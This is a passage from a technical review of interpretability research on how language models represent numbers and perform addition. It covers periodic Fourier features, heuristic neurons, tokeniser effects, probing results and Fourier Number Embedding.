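The two representations imply different ways of adding. On a circle of period 100, turning by 38 steps and then by 47 arrives at 85 directly. With separate digits, the tens digits 3 and 4 add to 7, and the model needs the carry from 8 + 7 to reach 8. There is some evidence that models handle carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds that when a model adds several numbers, its internal states for one digit of the answer form separate groups according to the incoming carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) finds that models use a shortcut that looks only one digit ahead for a carry, and that they fail when a carry passes through several digits. Models may therefore combine circular representations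 with digit-by-digit steps, perhaps in proportions that depend on the length of the numbers.

Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama 3 8B uses its digit circles. They gave it prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn, which should change that digit by 5, so that rotating the tens circle changes 375 to 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. When they instead changed a linear representation of the number's value, they succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles thus affect the answer, but the many failures suggest that other representations do too, or that the information had already moved elsewhere in the model.

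### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models don't use a single method for arithmetic. They studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3 on all four basic operations. For each operation, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer of Llama 3 8B were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this neuron and others with different rules each add a little to the score of the correct answer, 158.

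*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists the kinds of rule that Nikankin and colleagues identified. A rule can be that a number lies in a certain range, has a certain remainder, contains a certain digit pattern, or equals the other number, or that a neuron promotes a small set of results in division. Nikankin and colleagues assigned a rule to a neuron if the prompts that most strongly activated the neuron overlapped sufficiently with those the rule predicted. By this test, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one rule.

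Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fit the rule, and by less on other prompts. The remaining accuracy is what one would expect if several rules support each answer. Removing a prompt's own rule neurons lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons chosen at random from other rules.

The researchers call the Fourier account "only a partial view", but some of their rules are periodic. A neuron that is active for odd results is a pure wave of period 2, plus a constant. A neuron that is active only for results ending in 3 repeats every ten numbers, but because it responds to just one of the ten possible last digits, its power is spread over periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2, with no more than 22% in any of them. Range rules serve the same purpose as the slow waves in GPT-2-XL, although it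 takes many slow waves to make an interval with sharp ends.

The two accounts therefore overlap on much of what the neurons respond to, but differ on whether the neurons carry out one coordinated calculation. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation are important only for that operation, which favours separate rules. But as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge, the categories came from researchers looking for patterns that people recognise. A neuron that carries part of a wave could easily look like it follows a rule about remainders or ranges. A direct comparison would replace the same neurons with fitted waves, then with rules, and measure accuracy each time.

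Anthropic also found a mixture in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) trains more interpretable components to imitate the model's feed-forward layers, then traces how these components, called features, influence one another on a given prompt. According to the notes in *Paper of the Day*, some of the features for addition represent the sum and others act as lookup tables. They also differ in precision, with some representing the last digit and others exact or approximate ranges. Last-digit features repeat every ten numbers, unlike range features, so the mixture fits both the division into fast and slow waves and the rules about remainders and ranges. Because the features belong to the substitute components, we cannot tell from them whether any of the model's own neurons has a single frequency.

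### Adding months in base 10

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) come closest to connecting waves with individual neurons. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?", which look like addition modulo 12. The model represents the months in a circle, so one might expect it to add on that circle with waves of period 12, as small networks do.

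When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only then converts 14 to February. Researchers showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from that question into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then tended to answer 14, and never a month. Sometimes it answered 114, which differs from 14 by 100, so every wave whose period divides 100 has the same value at both numbers. Including these cases, the experiment gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time. Weekdays and hours gave similar results. Even when the model named the wrong month, copying its state often produced the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October.

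The sums appeared as waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The researchers located these waves using only ordinary addition. When they changed the waves in questions about months, weekdays and hours, the answers changed to match. This is strong evidence that the model uses the same waves for all these tasks. However, the researchers had to make the waves ten times their normal size, which suggests that other parts of the model also influence the answer.

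In layer 18, where the two inputs combine, addition depends mainly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes its output to the circle of the same period. For 18 + 4, the outputs of the period-10 neurons add up to an arrow on their circle pointing at 2, the last digit of 22. Neurons that share a frequency combine in the same way in a one-hidden-layer network.

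These groups help reconcile the two rival accounts. A single neuron can follow a rule, such as being active when both numbers are even, while also helping its group place the sum on a circle. Switching off just the two neurons with period 2 made the model give more probability to neighbouring numbers that were odd when the correct sum was even, or even when it was odd.

### Comparison with single-frequency neurons

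The 28 neurons resemble the single-frequency neurons of the theorems, but there are four differences.

- **Selection.** Feucht and colleagues chose neurons by how much of their output lay in the directions that carry the answer. The part in those directions had to be more than 0.4 times as long as the whole output vector, a threshold that few neurons in the layer reached. This favours neurons that write to the circles, and it probably missed some with long periods, since the errors that remained were mostly in sums of two large numbers.
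- **Shape.** The researchers grouped neurons by how often their activity repeats. Activity that repeats every ten numbers can still contain waves of periods 5, 2.5 and 2, so a neuron in the period-10 group need not have a single frequency.
- **Inputs.** Unlike the neurons in the theorems, a neuron in Llama computes two quantities from the internal state, applies the SiLU function to one of them, and multiplies the results. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one input through each quantity. This gives the model a direct way to multiply information about the two inputs, a job the theorems leave to the squared activation. In ordinary addition, all 28 neurons read both inputs through both quantities.
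- **Choice of periods.** The margin theorem requires every frequency, whereas Llama has a few periods tied to base 10, even for questions about 12 months or 7 days.

Patching and deletion experiments show that language models have periodic features and use them to add. None of these experiments establishes the stronger claim that the models have single-frequency neurons in the theorems' sense. The models tested are also fairly old (Llama 3.1 dates from 2024), and a limited search up to October 2026 found no comparable study of a model released in 2026.

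## How the tokeniser shapes periodic features

The tokeniser determines whether a sum wraps round. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen use one token per digit. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for each number of up to three digits, so longer numbers take several tokens.

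### One sum, cut two ways

If every number has its own token, the answer to 587 + 646 is the token 1233. Each possible sum has a different token, so the sum is not reduced modulo any number.

With three-digit tokens counted from the right, the answer becomes two tokens, 1 and 233. The last token is the sum modulo 1000, and 100 + 133 has the same last token. In longer numbers, carries also come in. For 412,587 + 305,646, the lower groups add up to 1233, which leaves 233 and carries 1. The upper groups then give 412 + 305 + 1 = 718. In general, each group of the answer is

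c = (a + b + γ) mod 1000

where the carry γ is 0 or 1, and always 0 for the lowest group.

A wave suits this task if it completes a whole number of cycles in 1000 steps, so that it has the same value at 1233 and 233. Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 do this, but a wave with period 7 does not, because 1233 and 233 leave remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 7.

Some tokenisers group digits from the left instead. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B does this, so a sum of 1233 becomes 123 and 3, and the last token is the sum modulo 10. Tokens in the same position can also have different place values when digits are grouped from the left. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did arithmetic much better when commas forced the groups to start from the right, though the gap was smaller in larger models.

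### Peaks without readable residues

*Convergent Evolution* (April 2026) tests how the tokeniser, training data, architecture and optimiser affect periodic features. It measures whether the Fourier spectrum of the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 has peaks at certain periods, and whether a linear probe (here a logistic regression) can read a number's remainder modulo T from its embedding.

The paper scores probes with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

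κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A probe at chance has a κ of 0, and a perfect probe has a κ of 100%. For the last digit (T = 10), a κ of 85.4% corresponds to an accuracy of 86.9%.

The researchers found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent models such as Mamba, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. The same peaks appeared in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, but a probe given only these counts performed no better than chance.

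The paper's Theorem 1 concerns the total power at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on). With no such power, it says, no linear probe can beat chance, but any amount of power is compatible with a probe that barely beats it. The proof of the second claim places each number n on a line:

e(n) = A (n mod T) + B ⌊n/T⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. For T = 10, the first term depends on the last digit and the second on the remaining digits. If B is tiny, numbers with the same last digit form a cluster, and a probe can separate the ten clusters. If B is more than 9A, the numbers lie in their usual order. A linear probe can only cut the line into ten intervals, and any ten consecutive numbers include each last digit once, so the probe can identify the last digit of at most 10.9% of 1,000 numbers. The power at period 10 and its harmonics depends only on A, so it is the same in both cases.

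The first part of the theorem holds for a logistic regression fitted to all the numbers, but not for every linear classifier. For example, if 0, 1, 2 and 3 are at positions −1, 0, 1 and 0, there is no power at period 2, yet the rule "even if above 0.5, otherwise odd" classifies three of the four correctly. The second part is about spectral power, which can be present without a peak. When B = 10A, the construction reduces to the number line e(n) = An, whose spectrum has power at period 10 but no peak there.

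An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had more Fourier power at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but probes for the last digit did no better than chance on the LSTM. Numbers with the same last digit differed so much in other ways that the ten groups overlapped.

*Convergent Evolution* warns that spectra alone are unreliable evidence of modular structure, and cites Nanda et al. and Zhou et al. as studies that relied on them. But both studies also had evidence beyond spectra, because they removed Fourier components and measured how much performance fell.

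### Effects of data, architecture and optimiser

The researchers trained models of about 300 million parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web text, using Llama 3's tokeniser. They first kept the transformer and the optimiser (Muon) fixed and varied what the model could learn from the text.

| Training condition | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2% |
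| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0% |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0% |
| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number redrawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

All these models had nearly the same spectral peaks. Redrawing the numbers at random removes every link between a number and its context, so the peaks can arise just because some numbers occur more often than others. Whether a number's residue can be read from the model depends on context, including the surrounding words and other numbers.

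Architecture and optimiser also mattered. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 in the next table are modern recurrent networks.

| Architecture | κ with Muon | κ with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | Not reported | Chance |

Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to four made no difference. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's κ to 39% for the last digit and 85% for parity. Two classical word-embedding methods, PPMI and word2vec, reached 27.1% and 29.3% for the last digit.

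The original transformer's κ was 96.1% modulo 2, 63.5% modulo 5 and 34.9% modulo 4, and near chance modulo 3, 7 and 9. The last digit determines the remainder modulo 5, so converting the last-digit probe's answers would give a κ of at least 84% modulo 5. The embeddings therefore contain information about the remainder modulo 5 that a five-class linear probe can't fully extract.

In eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, κ was above 98% for moduli 2, 5 and 10. Some models also had readable remainders for moduli unrelated to base 10. In the largest, DeepSeek-V3, κ was 98.8% for modulus 3 and 84.4% for modulus 7.

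The researchers also probed the last token's internal state for numbers up to 999,999. For Llama 3 8B, the probe's accuracy was 92.1% modulo 1000 and at chance modulo 7. They present this as a harder test because the model has to combine several tokens. But 90% of the numbers in that range have six digits, and Llama's last token for a six-digit number already contains its last three digits, which give its value modulo 1000.

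The researchers tested whether readable residues help with arithmetic by further training two of their own models on addition of six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The model pretrained on the original text learned faster than the one pretrained on text with randomly redrawn numbers. Redrawing the numbers also removes everything else a model could learn about them from text, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of readable residues.

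### Learning addition from scratch

*Convergent Evolution* tests the tokeniser's role by training 300-million-parameter transformers from random weights only on addition. One task used numbers of one to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. The other used all pairs with a sum of at most 999, so every number was a single token.

| | Up to nine digits | Up to three digits |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per number | One to three | One |
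| Spectral peaks | At the expected periods with both optimisers | Varied with the optimiser and random start |
| κ modulo 2, 5 and 10 | Nearly perfect | Near chance |
| Accuracy on held-out sums | Nearly perfect | Varied |

On the three-digit task, the model trained with AdamW grokked from one of two random initialisations, after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, but did not fit all its training data from the other. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that GPT-2-XL did not develop high-frequency Fourier features when it learned single-token addition from scratch.

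The two tasks differ in more than their tokens, since the shorter one has only about 500,000 pairs. A closer comparison used six-digit addition with two tokenisers. The model developed the peaks and readable residues with three-digit tokens, but neither with tokens of up to six digits. The second tokeniser needs about a million number tokens instead of a thousand, so each one appears much less often in training, which may also have contributed to the difference.

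The researchers attribute the difference to the wrap-around at 1000. Predicting each output token is a modulo-1000 problem, and the models use the same matrix for input embeddings and output weights, so the task directly shapes the embeddings. They argue that this produces power at all the harmonics of period 1000, including periods 2, 5 and 10.

The wrap-round at 1000 explains why waves should complete a whole number of cycles in 1000, but not why periods 2, 5 and 10 dominate. Every nonconstant frequency in the discrete Fourier transform of 1,000 embeddings meets that condition, and an embedding made of a single circle with period 1000 has no power at periods 2, 5 and 10. If the tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, as in Llama 3.1 8B, answers of four or seven digits end in a one-digit token. That token is the sum modulo 10, which would favour period 10 directly and could be part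 of the reason these periods dominate.

The number base affects which periodic features the models learn. In models that learned six-digit addition in base 10, probes modulo 2, 5 and 10 were perfectly accurate. In base 15, the same was true of probes modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the Fourier peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. The researchers point out that 10 = 2 × 5 and 15 = 3 × 5 split into coprime factors, so the Chinese remainder theorem applies, whereas 16 = 2⁴ does not split this way.

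This cannot be a general condition for Fourier features, because small networks learn them for prime moduli, which don't split into smaller factors. Perhaps the base-16 model used waves that a probe for parity or another small modulus cannot detect. On a circle with a long period, for example, even and odd numbers alternate, and no straight line separates them.

### Building the waves into the embeddings

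Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FoNE*, supplied the waves directly instead of waiting for training to produce them. Their method, Fourier Number Embedding, gives each number a single token and computes its embedding with a formula. For whole numbers, it uses one circle for each digit position, with periods 10, 100, 1000 and so on:

(cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T)) for T = 10, 100, 1000, …

The number 18 is at 288° on the circle of period 10 and at 64.8° on the circle of period 100. Digits after the decimal point correspond to smaller periods, such as 1 and 0.1.

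The model outputs two coordinates for each digit, and the decoder picks the best match among ten points spaced 36° apart on a circle. Copying the input circles to the output can give the wrong tens digit. For example, the angle for 18 is 64.8°, which is closer to the point for 2 (72°) than to the point for the correct tens digit, 1 (36°). The model must therefore learn to convert the smooth position into the correct tens digit.

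The researchers trained transformers from scratch on addition of six-digit decimals, with three digits after the point. With 38 million parameters, FoNE reached 99% accuracy after training on 6,400 examples. Models with ordinary tokens, either one per digit or up to three digits each, needed 409,600, or 64 times as many. With 51,200 examples, FoNE got every test sum right. With larger training sets, the final accuracies were:

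| Task | FoNE | One token per digit | Llama 3.2 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit decimal addition | 100% | 99.85% | 97.94% |
| Five-digit subtraction | 100% | 99.71% | 91.66% |
| Four-digit multiplication | 98.56% | 81.21% | 8.05% |

Besides using waves, FoNE differs in keeping each number in one token, giving every digit position a fixed place, and predicting each digit separately. An embedding without waves, which represents 567 as the three values 5, 6 and 7, reached 99.3% accuracy on decimal addition after 100 passes over the data. FoNE exceeded that after six. Although the version without waves used a different loss, the result suggests that much of the accuracy is possible without waves, and that waves mainly speed up learning.

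FoNE reached 100% accuracy on addition with period 10 alone, the same as with periods 2, 5 and 10 together. With only period 5, accuracy fell to about 1.5%, because digits such as 2 and 7 have the same position on that circle. The extra waves of periods 2 and 5 found in language models are therefore unnecessary for FoNE, though Zhou and colleagues think they may make a model's representation more robust.

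They also conclude that the periods should match the number base, but their results are less clear. On ordinary decimal addition, circles based on 11 and 12 reached 99.99% and 99.78%, while circles based on 13 reached only 1.06%. For numbers written in base 5, period 5 reached 100%, and period 8 reached 99.97%.

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) agrees that Fourier encodings make addition a simple local operation, but argues that FoNE does not meet the paper's criteria for a number encoding.

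### Usefulness and emergence

FoNE's results show that a transformer can use periodic features when it is given them, but not that training would produce them, because a formula fixes the features before training starts. Evidence that training produces them has to come from a network that could have learned something else.

In the single-token experiment in *Convergent Evolution*, periodic features did not form reliably. They could presumably have helped, since FoNE uses them with one token per number too. One difference is that FoNE's decoder splits the answer into digits, and finding each digit of a sum is a modular problem.

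A complete set of waves can also be useful even if a faint, early version of it gives little advantage. With weight decay, a wave that starts below the survival threshold described earlier shrinks, however useful it would be at full size. A network that is given the wave skips this stage.

FoNE's results on modular addition are another reason for caution. It reached 100% accuracy for modulus 97, compared with 0.89% for standard tokens, although none of its periods of 10 or more divides 97 evenly. Supplied periodic features can therefore help even when their periods don't match the modulus.

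### How base-10 addition departs from the theorems

Morwani and colleagues' proof of the margin theorem covers only odd moduli, whether prime or composite, so it does not apply to 10, 100 or 1000.

The theorem also requires every frequency, and modulus 1000 has 500 of them. Periods 10, 5 and 2 correspond to frequencies 100, 200 and 500. Waves with these periods depend only on the last digit, so they give zero margin unless the model also uses other features, such as the slow waves in GPT-2-XL.

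Carries break the modular rule because the upper group of a sum also depends on the lower groups. For example, the upper groups 412 and 305 give 717 without a carry and 718 with one. The lower groups produce a carry in 499,500 of the million possible pairs, or almost half. A carry shifts the phase of a wave of period 1000 by only 0.36°, but it shifts a wave of period 10 by 36° and a wave of period 2 by 180°.

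A model cannot work out the carry from the sum modulo 1000 alone. The pairs 587 + 646 and 100 + 133 both leave 233, but only the first carries. The carry depends on whether the full sum reached 1000, and waves of the sum that repeat every 1000 steps have the same values at 233 and 1233.

Number tokens also appear with unequal frequency in ordinary text, whereas the full table contains each pair once. If every pair appeared at least once, unequal frequencies would not change the largest possible margin, because the margin depends only on the worst case. But many sums appear rarely or never in ordinary text. Unequal frequencies also break the shift symmetry that separates the waves in the equations for early training, and they can produce spectral peaks without any arithmetic.

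Finally, no theorem about the margin of an addition table describes the training of a language model, whose embeddings must help predict the next token in many kinds of text. The token 911 may be part of a price, a telephone number or the name of a car. Replacing the numbers in the text with numbers from other documents lowered κ for the last digit from 85.4% to 28.8%, so the learned geometry depends heavily on these other uses.

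Training on nine-digit addition alone removes the influence of ordinary text. If the tokeniser groups digits in threes from the right, computing the lowest group of the sum is exactly addition modulo 1000, with no incoming carry. But the network is still a 12-layer transformer, the modulus is even, and the probes test embeddings rather than hidden neurons, so they cannot show whether any neuron has a single frequency.
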